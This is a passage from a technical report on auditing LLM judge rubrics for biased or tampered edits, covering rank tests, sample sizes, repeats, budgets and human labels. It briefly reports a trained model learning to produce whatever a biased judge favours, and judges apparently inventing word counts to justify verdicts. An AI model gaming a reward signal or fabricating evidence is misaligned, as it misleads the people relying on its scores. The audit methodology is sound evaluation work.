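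The harmless edits should therefore match the suspect edit in size, position and type. In the router rubric, the suspect clause "who will usually want to get straight to the fix" adds ten words after "a person without technical knowledge". A matching harmless edit could add "such as someone who has never changed a router setting", which puts ten words in the same place but only illustrates the existing criterion. Past revisions of the rubric can also supply realistic edits if the owner can vouch that they are harmless.

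#### How large a bias the rank test finds

Nineteen rewordings make a p-value of 5% possible, but a biased rubric won't always produce one that low. The table gives the chance of flagging a biased rubric at the 5% level. These figures are my own calculations, which assume that harmless shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero and that the audit has enough items to measure every shift exactly.

| Harmless rewordings | The auditor flags the suspect if it ranks | Suspect's shift is twice the standard deviation of harmless shifts | Three times |
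|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | first of 20 | 41% | 95% |
| 39 | first or second of 40 | 47% | over 99% |
| 99 | in the top five of 100 | 53% | over 99% |

Going from 19 to 99 rewordings raises the chance of catching the smaller bias only from 41% to 53%. Harmless edits produce shifts of that size about one time in 20, so no number of rewordings would make the bias stand out reliably. For a test at the 5% level, 19 well-matched rewordings are sensible, but the auditor should expect to detect only biases about three times the usual harmless shift or more. At the 1% level, an auditor with 99 rewordings would catch a bias three times the usual harmless shift about 77% of the time.

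#### More items do not bring the wordings closer together

The shift measured for a harmless rewording is its true shift, meaning the shift over an unlimited supply of items, plus sampling error from the particular items used. More items reduce only the sampling error. The table shows the effect of adding items if the true shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and 10% of items are discordant, which makes the sampling error about √(0.10/*n*) (own arithmetic, all figures in percentage points).

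| Items | Spread of true shifts | Sampling error | Spread the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 20,000 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Going from 200 to 2,000 items makes the benign band much narrower, and the next 18,000 hardly change it.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same limit for a change of judge model. The study split the variation in 350,000 judgments into parts due to the system under evaluation, the item, the judge and their combinations. The error variance in comparing two systems' scores comes from four terms:

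σ²(system × item)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(system × judge)/*n*ⱼ + σ²(system × item × judge)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + σ²(noise)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

Here *n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ and *n*ᵣ are the numbers of items, judges and repeats. The system × judge term arises because some judges favor some systems. It doesn't contain *n*ᵢ, so more items can't reduce it. For a single judge, this puts a ceiling on reliability, the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. On MT-Bench the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.80 for the six current models in that panel.

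The same algebra applies to wording, with rewordings in place of judges. The variance between wordings shrinks only when the auditor averages over more of them, but it may be small to begin with. When Anand had the judges compare pairs of responses in both orders instead of scoring each response, the system × judge term almost disappeared and the ceiling rose to 0.986. An auditor has to run several wordings to find out how much they vary.

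This also limits what one can conclude from JudgeSense, which has only five templates per task. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the templates as "a fixed set, not a sample", so their intervals apply only to those wordings. More items would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how a judge responds to a sixth template.

### Items

The number of items needed depends on the size of the shift and on how many verdicts change in total. Each item counts as +1 if its verdict moves in the named direction, −1 if it moves the other way and 0 if it stays the same. The average of these values is the signed shift, δ. The average of their squares is ψ, the share of discordant items (those whose verdict changes), so the variance of a single item's value is ψ − δ², or ψ if there is no real shift.

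With *n* items and no real shift, the standard error is √(ψ/*n*), and a two-sided test at 5% calls a shift significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real shift δ to pass that mark 80% of the time, it has to exceed it by 0.84 of its own standard errors:

δ = 1.96√(ψ/*n*) + 0.84√((ψ − δ²)/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the usual sample-size formula for McNemar's test:

*n* = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

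The table applies it to four cases, and the calculations are my own. The shifts in the first and third rows are the accuracy losses that Ding and colleagues measured in the domain of use. They don't report how many verdicts changed in total, so I assumed 20%.

| Case | Signed shift δ | Discordant share ψ | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered rubric on real-world questions | 9.5 points | 20% | 172 |
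| Router rubric with the extra clause | 7.7 points | 14.7% | 193 |
| Tampered rubric on creative writing | 4.6 points | 20% | 739 |
| Small shift | 2 points | 10% | 1,958 |

Detecting small shifts takes many items because *n* grows roughly with 1/δ². It also grows with the discordant share, ψ. If every changed verdict in the first row had moved the same way, ψ would be 9.5% and 81 items would be enough. If ψ were 40%, detecting the same shift would take 346. A pilot run of about a hundred items gives a rough value for ψ before the auditor commits to a sample size.

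The judge's own noise increases ψ. In the earlier example, the judge's probability of a pass rises from 50% to 55% on every item. About half of its verdicts differ between any two runs, so detecting the shift takes 1,566 items. If the judge had no noise and the same 5-point shift came from 5% of items all moving in the same direction, 155 items would be enough.

These figures are for detecting any difference at all. Evidence of tampering requires more, because the shift also has to exceed the benign band. If *M* is the edge of the band, treated as known, the auditor needs roughly

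*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ψ − δ²) / (δ − *M*)²

In the router example, the shift is 7.7 points and the band ends at 3.1, so the audit needs about 520 items instead of 193. A shift of 4 points, just outside the band, would need about 14,000. For a shift that close to the edge, reading the edit and asking who made it is a better use of time than collecting more verdicts.

### Shifts confined to one topic

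Extra items help only if they come from the part of the traffic where the rubric fails. In the first of Ding and colleagues' cases, the tampered rubric changed benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points. Detecting that change would take about 98,000 benchmark items, assuming 20% of them are discordant.

The same can happen within a single product. Suppose the suspect rubric changes 80% of the verdicts on billing questions, always in the same direction, and billing makes up 1% of the support traffic. The overall shift is 0.8 points. If 5% of all verdicts change, the auditor needs about 6,100 randomly chosen items to detect that shift, and only about 61 of them will concern billing.

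Ten billing questions would have been enough. About eight of the verdicts would change in the same direction, and even six changes, all in the same direction, give a p-value of 0.03. The chance of at least six changes among the ten questions is 97%. Figures here without a named source are own calculations.

The auditor doesn't know in advance to look at billing. If no topic has a real shift, testing 50 independent topics separately at the 5% level gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each topic is tested at the 0.1% level. The number of extra items this stricter threshold requires depends on the size of the shift within the topic.

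| Shift within the topic | Discordant share in the topic | Items, testing one topic | Items per topic, testing 50 | Total for 50 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 80% | 9 | 15 | 750 |
| 20 points | 25% | 47 | 104 | 5,200 |

For the extreme bias, sampling every topic equally takes about an eighth as many items as random sampling. For the moderate bias, the correction more than doubles the number of items per topic, and the total is large. Random sampling would still do far worse, because a 20-point shift on 1% of the traffic is only 0.2 points overall.

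An auditor can accept some false alarms to reduce the cost. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a strict correction for their four main conclusions, one for each task. For individual judges' results they used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which they set to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 10%. Under that rule, 68 of the 87 judge-task combinations that met their bar for repeatability showed a significant loss of agreement. For a first look at 50 topics, the looser method makes sense as long as the auditor retests every flagged topic on new items.

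With the rank test, the auditor would need 999 harmless rewordings to reach 0.1% in each of the 50 topics. The auditor can instead find each rubric's largest shift in any topic, then rank the suspect rubric's largest shift against those of the harmless rewordings. This gives a single p-value for all the topics, so 19 rewordings are still enough for 5%. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing with discrete data* (2026) confirms that ranking maxima in this way is valid if exchangeability holds.

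The drawback is that the suspected shift now has to exceed the largest of 19 × 50 = 950 topic shifts. With 15 items per topic and 10% of verdicts changing at random, the largest would typically be four or five items, or about 30 points. The 80-point billing shift would easily exceed that, but a 20-point shift would not.

### Repeats

How many repeats an audit needs depends on whether individual verdicts matter or only their average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* examined individual verdicts by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two strong responses to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority for that question. The study then drew smaller samples from the 50 trials to see how often the majority verdict in a smaller sample matched the majority verdict across all 50.

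| Questions | Trials for a 90% match | Trials for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| Easy (under 10% of verdicts differ from the majority) | 1 | 3 |
| Hard (10% or more) | 15 | more than 50 |

The average of 11 trials is therefore too many for about half of the questions and far too few for the others. This average may also be an underestimate, because the smaller samples come from the same 50 trials that define the right answer, which makes them more likely to match it. The response pairs were chosen to be close in quality, so a judge comparing clearly different responses would need fewer trials.

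Changing the prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of the study's 20 cases. Noise probably explains only about one of these reversals, since the majority of 20 trials differed from the majority of 50 about 3% of the time, and this error could occur with either prompt. To estimate a reversal rate of about 25% to within five points, the study would have needed roughly 290 cases.

An audit that measures a signed shift over many items rarely needs many repeats. Suppose the true shift varies between items with variance *H*, and noise adds variance *E* to the difference between two single calls. With *n* items and *R* repeats of each prompt, the variance of the average shift is (*H* + *E*/*R*)/*n*. For a fixed number of calls, *nR*, this is smallest when *R* is 1, because new items reduce both kinds of variance while repeats reduce only the noise. Adding items is therefore better when they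 are cheap, but adding repeats is better if each item needs an expensive human label or the supply of items is limited.

#### Why an audit still needs two calls

Some repeats are necessary because the auditor can't measure the judge's noise from single calls. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows how noise can look like sensitivity to wording. Its measure of wording effects is the average squared distance between each prompt's verdict probabilities and the average over all prompts. As a check, the researchers gave Qwen identical text under different prompt labels, so the true value was zero. With two calls per prompt and candidate order, the uncorrected measure was still 0.041, because small samples differ at random even when the prompts are equivalent.

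The inflation equals (*K* − 1)*U*/(2*KR*), where *K* is the number of prompts, *R* is the number of calls for each prompt and order, and *U* is the probability that two identical calls disagree. To remove it, Feng and colleagues estimate agreement from pairs of different calls, which requires at least two calls for each combination of item, prompt and order. In the test with identical prompts, this changed the estimate to −0.005. The correction can also change which judge appears less sensitive to wording. With 50 items, six prompts and four calls, Qwen3.6 appeared more sensitive than Gemma 3 before correction (0.025 against 0.019) but less sensitive after it (0.005 against 0.018).

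For this measure, unlike for the signed shift, adding repeats helps more than adding items. Feng and colleagues prove that the smallest wording effect a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/(*R*√(*NK*)), where *R* is the number of repeats, *N* the number of items and *K* the number of prompts. Doubling the repeats halves the smallest detectable effect, while doubling the items or the prompts reduces it by only 29%. The result treats the items and prompts as fixed, so it doesn't show how well the effect generalises to new ones.

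They work out two designs for 95% power at a 5% significance level. The last column converts their measure into a typical change in the probability of a verdict, assuming only two possible verdicts. The conversion and the number of calls are this report's own calculations.

| Items | Prompts | Calls per prompt and order | Total calls, both orders | Detectable effect | Typical change in probability |
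|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 15,360 | 0.0226 | 11 points |
| 152 | 6 | 16 | 29,184 | 0.0073 | 6 points |

These are guaranteed levels, so the designs may detect somewhat smaller effects in practice.

#### Temperature and cached replies

Lowering the temperature reduces the need for repeats but not for rewordings. When Feng and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0 for Qwen3.6-27B, the probability that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to under 1%, but the corrected wording effect rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. At a high temperature, a judge that slightly prefers one verdict under one wording and the opposite verdict under another gives mixed verdicts under both. At zero, it gives the preferred verdict almost every time, so the two wordings almost always disagree. The auditor should therefore use the temperature the judge normally runs at. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*,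 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority even at zero.

Each repeat also has to be a new call to the judge. Anand found that 99.8% of the initial repeats were identical copies because the gateway that passed requests to the models had returned stored replies. This would make any judge look perfectly consistent. Anand discovered the problem only because the study logged each reply's identifier, so an auditor should log it too and reject duplicates.

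### Checking what the sample could have detected

If an audit finds no significant shift, the auditor needs to know how large a shift it would have found. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate the minimum detectable effect for each judge and task as 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 + 0.84, as in the formula for items) and compare it with the loss of agreement they measured.

| Task | Judges that met the repeatability bar | Judges whose measured loss was below the minimum detectable effect |
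|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0 |
| Factuality | 24 | 10 |
| Preference | 20 | 13 |
| Relevance | 24 | 13 |
| **Total** | **87** | **36** |

In these 36 cases, a small loss isn't evidence that the judge is stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues call such results uninformative.

That is a little too strong, because a loss below the minimum detectable effect can still be significant. The limit is 2.8 standard errors, and a loss of 2.3 would be significant at 5%. Only 19 of the 87 results were not significant, so about 17 of the 36 below the limit must have been. These judges probably do lose agreement when the prompt changes, but the measured size of the loss is unreliable. For Gemini 3.7 Flash on factuality, for instance, the loss was 0.016 with an interval from 0.004 to 0.032. An auditor should calculate the minimum detectable effect before running the audit and change the design if that effect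 is larger than the smallest shift that would matter.

#### Items that come in groups

The formulas for the number of items assume that the items are independent. The 250 relevance items in JudgeSense come from only 50 search topics, and the 250 coherence items come from 92 source documents. If a rewording changes the verdict on one item, it may be more likely to change the verdicts on other items about the same topic.

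The formula that Kohli applied to a panel of judges also works for a group of items, with the correlation between the items replacing the correlation between the judges' errors. For example, 250 items in groups of five are equivalent to 179 independent items if the correlation is 0.1, and to 83 if it is 0.5 (own arithmetic).

In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty intervals by resampling whole topics or documents instead of individual items, and no interval widened by more than 0.002. Those intervals are for the average over all judges on a task, so a single judge's interval could widen more. The calculation needs no new judge calls, and an auditor of support questions can do it by resampling whole conversations or customers.

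### A complete budget

An audit of the suspect router rubric could use 21 prompts: the reference, the suspect and 19 harmless rewordings. With 300 items, both candidate orders and two repeats, it makes

21 × 300 × 2 × 2 = 25,200 judge calls.

If 10% of the items are discordant for a typical rewording, and the true shifts of harmless rewordings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the minimum detectable shift between the reference and the suspect is about 5 points. A true shift of 7.7 points, like the one in the router example, would rank first of 20 about 85% of the time, compared with about 30% for a true shift of 4 points. I calculated these figures without including the benefit of averaging each item's four calls, so they are slightly pessimistic.

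The call count includes both response orders because judges tend to favor a position. In Anand's pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. If this bias is the same under every prompt, it cancels when the auditor subtracts one prompt's results from another's. But a rewording can change the bias, and then a change that looks like a preference for short responses may be a preference for the first response. Running both orders separates the two effects. A judge that scores one response at a time needs only half as many calls.

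#### Stopping early

The harmless rewordings account for 22,800 of the 25,200 calls, but the auditor often doesn't need all of them. The suspect has to rank first of 20 to count as significant, so the auditor can stop as soon as one harmless rewording shifts verdicts at least as much as the suspect does. Stopping early doesn't increase the rate of false alarms, because the auditor still flags a rubric only if the suspect shifts verdicts more than all 19 harmless rewordings.

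The audit can stop once the suspect edit no longer ranks first. If the edit is harmless, the chance that it still ranks first after *k* rewordings is 1/(*k* + 1), so the audit needs an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/19, or about 3.5 rewordings. Auditing a harmless edit would then take about 6,700 calls on average, while a heavily biased rubric would usually require the full 25,200. The auditor should choose the rewordings in advance and run them in random order. Stopping early leaves the benign band incomplete, and the owner may want the full band for later audits.

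#### What to cut

If the full budget is still too large, the auditor can make these cuts in order. Each row includes the cuts above it.

| Cut | Calls left | What the audit loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25,200 | |
| Run each harmless rewording once instead of twice | 13,800 | The noise estimate for each harmless rewording, and with it the corrected measure of how much they differ |
| Show each item in one order, chosen at random and the same for every prompt | 6,900 | The ability to tell a changed position bias from a changed preference on a given item |
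| Use 150 items instead of 300 | 3,450 | Sensitivity: the minimum detectable shift rises from about 5 points to about 7 |
| Use 12 harmless rewordings instead of 19 | 2,400 | Any chance of significance at 5% by rank, since the lowest possible p-value is 8% |

Repeats are the first thing to cut because they add the least to the measurement of a signed shift. The reference and suspect wordings keep their repeats so that the auditor can still measure the noise in the main comparison. But the ranking should use only one call per item for every wording, because the harmless rewordings have only one.

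The next cut, judging each item in one random order instead of both, does less harm if the auditor uses some of the savings for new items. Judging 600 items in one random order each takes as many calls as judging 300 in both, and it usually gives a more precise estimate of the overall shift. If the judge has a strong position bias, though, it may be better to keep both orders and cut items first. Feng and colleagues found that, for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, candidate order had a larger estimated effect on verdicts than any other source they measured, including call noise.

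None of these versions would reveal the billing problem, because 300 random items would include only about three billing questions. The auditor can check for such problems separately by running only the reference and suspect prompts on 15 items from each of 50 topics, in one order and without repeats, which takes 1,500 calls. If a topic stands out, running all 21 prompts on 15 new items from it takes another 315 calls.

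Rewordings are the last thing to cut. With 12, the auditor can still report that the suspect rewording shifted verdicts more than any other, and by how much, but has to rely on the size of the gap and the text of the edit instead of a significance test.

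## What a passed audit does not rule out

Suppose the router rubric passes every test so far. Its verdicts barely move under rewording, they follow a reversed criterion, and their difference from the frozen reference stays inside the benign band. The verdicts could still be wrong, because each test compares one set of the judge's verdicts with another, and an error that appears in both sets cancels out. Hassell and colleagues concede this about their own workbench. A judge that stays stable under every edit may still apply a wrong rubric, and an audit without correct labels can't show that a stable verdict is valid.

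### A bias that every wording shares

If people would pass 60% of a set of replies and the judge passes the same 75% under every wording of the rubric, the flip rate and signed shift are zero and every cell of the agreement matrix is 1.00. The audit therefore does not detect the 15-point difference. Reversing a criterion exposes a judge that ignores its rubric, but a lenient judge can follow the rubric and still pass too many replies.

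Biases of this kind are common. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge setups with workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from the workers' own occupations. On a nine-point scale, a 7 meant the answer was usable without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the setups accepted anything from 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9% (Llama-3.3-70B). All 33 average scores differed from the workers' by more than sampling error, and 29 were too low. The setups included different prompts, worked examples, ensembles and fine-tuned models, but none of these consistently brought the scores back to the workers' scale. The setups differed in much more than wording, so the study doesn't show how far rewording alone would move a judge towards the workers' ratings.

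Some shared biases can be detected without people. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks. For 16 of them, they measured test-retest reliability (the judge's agreement with itself over three to five runs) and position bias (how far the first response's share of wins departs from one half when the judge sees every pair in both orders). Two widely used judges had reliability above 0.95 but also position bias above 0.10.

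| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Share of verdicts for the favored position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 63% |

I calculated the last column myself, leaving out ties. Qwen had the highest reliability of all the judges. Position bias can survive repeated calls and averaging. Norman and colleagues used only one judge template, so they didn't test whether the bias persists under other wordings. If it does, a wording audit that shows each pair in a single order will miss it.

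Swapping the candidates reveals position bias, but the result depends on the measure. MiniMax-M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 in that study, yet Yang and colleagues found that it changed 14.7% of its verdicts on another benchmark when they swapped the candidates. The benchmarks differ, but the first measure is also a net figure, like the signed shift, so opposite changes can cancel. Leniency has no equivalent test, because an auditor can't learn how many replies should pass by editing the prompt.

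#### What human labels add

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the items. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a correction that uses the labels to remove the judge's average bias:

corrected pass rate = *p̂* − (1/*m*) Σ (*Ŷ*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ)

Here *p̂* is the judge's pass rate on a large unlabelled set, *m* is the number of labelled items, and *Ŷ*ⱼ and *Y*ⱼ are the judge's and the person's verdicts on labelled item *j*, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The sum divided by *m* is the signed shift between people and the judge. Suppose the judge passes 75% of 10,000 replies. On 200 labelled replies, it passes 34 that people fail and fails 4 that people pass, a shift of +15 points. The corrected rate is 60%, with a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 from the 200 human labels alone. By the sample-size formula for signed shifts, about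 64 labelled replies would detect a bias of this size 80% of the time (own arithmetic).

The correction fixes the average but not the individual verdicts. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the judges' scores to the workers' ratings, the average bias nearly disappeared, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the remaining variation is disagreement among workers, since each answer had only one rating. Weak agreement on individual answers is tolerable in a benchmark that reports an average, but it matters more for preference labels, because the training algorithm uses each label separately.

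The owner also needs to compare the result that the judge's scores will be used to calculate, such as the acceptance rate. GPT-OSS-120B's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', the smallest gap among the 33 judges, yet it accepted 78.4% of the answers because its scores clustered near the cut-off.

Human labels are most needed where a rubric has no checkable answer. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues had five LLM judges and three people score answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the judges' scores correlated with one another about as strongly as the people's did (0.356 and 0.357), but the correlation between judges and people was only 0.207. On whether the answer met the task's verifiable constraints, the correlation between judges and people was 0.418, compared with 0.474 between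 people.

#### When the criterion itself is wrong

A shared bias can also come from the rubric's stated criteria. The router rubric doesn't require a warning about the Wi-Fi password, so no faithful paraphrase will require one either, and people who label replies using the rubric won't look for one. To find such an omission, some of the labellers should judge replies by the owner's purpose without reading the rubric first, for instance by answering whether the reply would leave the customer better off.

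When judges' scores differ from human labels, it can be hard to tell which kind of bias is responsible. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave four judges the same criterion texts for seven sets of items with graded criteria. On every set, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For learner essays, the average chance-corrected agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. On six of the seven sets, all four judges were harsher than the people. But the people had worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while the judges used rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote. The models may be harsh, or the raters may have followed conventions that the new rubrics left out.

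Human labels are also flawed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that annotators defer to authority and overlook misinformation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* collects human baselines of 81% agreement on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena. The owner should therefore collect several labels per item and, as *PromptOps* (2026) advises, compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.

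### A reference that was biased from the start

The frozen-reference comparison measures the difference between two prompts. If the reference and the suspect both favor short replies by ten points, the difference is zero. If somebody then rewrites the rubric to remove that bias, the comparison shows a shift towards long replies well outside the benign band, so the repaired prompt looks worse than the biased one.

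An audit that rewords only the instructions can miss a bias caused by the judge prompt's worked examples, because every variant keeps the same examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment in which a yes-or-no judge graded a fixed set of answers to questions about videos, and only the number of examples ending in "yes" varied. A surplus of "yes" examples raised the answers' measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, and the judge accepted far more answers than people did. An equal surplus of "no" examples had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge's verdicts on individual items remained unreliable. Nobody has yet tested whether scored or pairwise judges behave the same way.

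An owner can guard against a biased reference by asking for a second one from an independent author who knows what the judge is for and has read the underlying policy, but not the existing rubric. Suppose the suspect prompt's signed shift is +7.7 points against the first reference and +0.5 against the second. Then the suspect agrees with an independent reading of the policy, and the first reference differs from both. Human labels on the items where the two references disagree can settle which one is right. Two authors may read a vague policy differently, so some disagreement is normal and may show that the policy needs to be clearer.

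A provenance record stored with each reference should list the people and models that wrote it, the policy text they used, the source of the worked examples, and the human labels the owner checked it against. If the owner later learns that one of these sources was faulty, they can use the records to find every reference that depends on it.

#### Variants from a writer with the same bias

The harmless variants can also be biased. Suppose twelve rewordings by neutral people would shift verdicts by −2 to +2 points, while a language model's rewordings shift them by +1 to +6 because the model often inserts words such as "clear" and "direct". A suspect edit that shifts verdicts by +5 would be far outside the first range but inside the second. The validator may not help, since a model with the same tendency could easily classify "clear and direct" as neutral.

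*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how websites try to get AI search engines to cite them, reviews studies with a similar design and warns that circularity is worst when one model produces the rewrite, the response and the score. It recommends using different model families for the writer and the judge, hiding from the judge which version it is scoring, and checking a sample by hand. Using different families only partly helps, because judges from different developers tend to make the same errors.

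A band of shifts centred well away from zero suggests that the variants share a tendency that the reference lacks. An auditor can follow up with little effort by writing a few variants by hand and comparing their shifts with those of the model-written variants.

### Topics that the items leave out

An audit can't detect verdict shifts on topics missing from its items. If the items include no billing questions, the suspect rubric could reverse every billing verdict without changing any number in the report. A random sample can also miss a topic. A topic that makes up 0.5% of the traffic is absent from 22% of random 300-item samples (own arithmetic). The previous section gives the number of items needed to test each topic separately, but the auditor has to know that the topic exists.

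Results from one kind of item transfer poorly to others. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness. Ranks exaggerate the change a little because the judges' MT-Bench scores were close together, but Llama's chance-corrected agreement with the labels also fell from 0.465 to 0.283, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.489 to 0.875. The benchmarks were all in English, so a team whose customers write in Hindi can't infer much from these results.

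Owners should validate the judge on each domain where they use it. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) did this on a small scale. Three volunteers labelled 60 pairs from an engineering forum and three labelled 60 from a cooking forum. In both domains, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The volunteers didn't need expertise, so the check is weak evidence that the judge recognizes sound engineering.

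Sampling from the items the judge is currently grading brings in topics, languages and question styles that nobody thought to include. It also keeps up with changes in the responses, which matters most when the judge's verdicts are used to train a model. The model can learn to produce whatever the judge favors, as in the experiment with the deliberately biased judge. An audit set collected before training may contain too few responses of this kind to reveal the bias, while a sample taken during training would contain more.

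A random sample of live traffic gives rare cases little weight, even when an error on them would be serious. Owners can add a fixed number of these cases, for example questions about medical devices on a customer's network, and report their results separately. Even then, a clean result applies only to traffic like that in the audit, and may not hold if users' questions change.

### Verdicts that hold while the reasons change

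Wording audits compare verdicts, and most judges also write a justification. Two runs can return the same verdict for different reasons.

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, measured the stability of judges' verdicts and reasoning at the human-resources software company Workday. Four judge models checked 320 generated performance reviews and career statements based on invented employees. For each text, the judge answered a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text stayed within 200 words, and justified each answer. Each judge repeated the whole exercise 90 times at temperature zero. Verdict stability is the share of runs that gave the same answer. To measure reasoning stability, a program extracted the main evidence from each justification (a number, a quotation or a short claim), grouped near-identical evidence using embeddings, and reported the share of runs in the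 largest group.

Verdict stability averaged 99.3% to 99.99%, depending on the application and the type of question. Reasoning stability varied far more.

| Question | Evidence compared | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | Number | 19.4% |
| Does the career statement meet its word limit? | Number | 29.8% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | Claim | 35.2% |
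| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | Claim | 83.3% |
| Does the review mention at least two project examples? | Quotation | 95.9% |
| Does the review use the required phrase about growth areas? | Quotation | 99.2% |

When checking word limits, the judges gave different counts in different runs but nearly always reached the same verdict. Shergadwala concludes that they invent evidence to support a verdict of compliance. This may be true, but the study has no correct labels and doesn't compare the judges' counts with the real ones. If the limit is 200 words, a judge that estimates a 150-word review at 145, 152 and 158 words is right to pass it every time, but the same imprecision could change the verdict on a review of about 200 words. An audit with few reviews near the limit would report near-perfect stability.

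Low reasoning stability can also be harmless. A career statement may contain several action-oriented verbs, so citing "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next isn't a contradiction. The measure also depends on the number of runs, because with only five, the largest group always holds at least 20% of them. For the 200-word question, it fell from 33.4% with five runs to 19.4% with all 90 pooled.

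The study repeated one prompt without rewording it, so it measures the noise in the judges' reasons. To learn whether a new wording changes the reasons, an auditor would have to compare them across wordings and subtract the variation that appears when the same prompt is repeated, as with verdicts. The judges, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, are also old by now.

Shergadwala's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the age of the models, is to have a program check word limits, required phrases and file formats, and to leave the judge only the questions a program can't answer. For those questions, the auditor can store the judge's justifications and compare them under the reference and suspect rubrics. If "gets straight to the point" appears in 4% of the justifications under one and 20% under the other, length is an obvious attribute to test. But a justification doesn't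 prove what caused the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising their style. The auditor can get better evidence by editing the feature the judge cites and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Legitimate revision or tampering

A change of emphasis often falls between a meaning-preserving edit and a meaning-changing one. The length of an edit doesn't show which kind it is. Chen and colleagues, who defined stability and responsiveness, point out that changing a two-word quantifier in a text can alter the correct verdict, while rewriting a paragraph may not. The criterion also matters, since making a reply more formal doesn't affect its accuracy but is relevant if the rubric scores tone. By the same test, an edit to the rubric has changed its content if a careful reader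 would decide some items differently under the new text.

A change to a rubric's content is legitimate if the person responsible for the criteria approved it knowing what it would do, and tampering if somebody made it to bias the verdicts. The clause about getting "straight to the fix" could be either. Here are three possible histories of that edit, using the invented figures from the frozen-reference example.

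| What happened | Recorded reason | Moved to short | Moved to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The support manager added the clause after customers complained about long replies | "Customers want shorter replies; expect short ones to win more often" | 112 | 35 |
| An editor tidied the sentence and didn't notice the effect | "Clearer wording" | 112 | 35 |
| An editor whose own product writes short replies wanted it to win | "Clearer wording" | 112 | 35 |

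The judge receives the same text whether the rubric was legitimately revised, accidentally changed or tampered with, so its verdicts are the same apart from noise. Statistics computed from those verdicts therefore cannot distinguish the three cases, even with a larger sample or a better test.

The owner can separate the first case from the other two using the edit history, which records who made the change, when, why, and who approved it. The owner can then check whether the stated reason matches the text and its measured effect. A shift that the editor predicted is reassuring, but a 7.7-point shift from an edit described as "clearer wording" needs an explanation. To separate the second case from the third, the owner needs evidence from outside the rubric, such as the editor's interests, their other edits, and logs of any judge runs they made beforehand. Even when the motive remains unclear,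 the owner can restore the reference and decide openly whether short replies should win.

Reviewing an edit before it takes effect also catches problems that can't be found from verdicts, such as wording that contradicts the policy but shifts verdicts only within the benign band. Reviewers should decide a few real items under both the old and new rubrics, not just say which they prefer. Edit histories can also be incomplete or untrue, so the owner needs the verdicts to check the recorded reasons.

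### How audit sets age

A fixed set of items becomes less informative each time somebody uses it to choose between rubrics. Suppose an owner tries ten revisions that are all as good as the original on the same 300 labelled items and keeps the most accurate. If each revision changes whether 10% of the verdicts are correct, chance alone will make the best of the ten look about 2.8 points more accurate than the original on average (own arithmetic, treating the ten results as independent). The expected gain on new items is zero, so accuracy on the original set overstates the quality of the chosen rubric.

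Lyu and Thompson had repeatedly inspected the 33 judge setups on their test items, so they treat every result on those items as exploratory. For their main claim about one fine-tuned judge, they fixed the predictions and thresholds in advance and tested the claim on a separate set with different tasks and workers.

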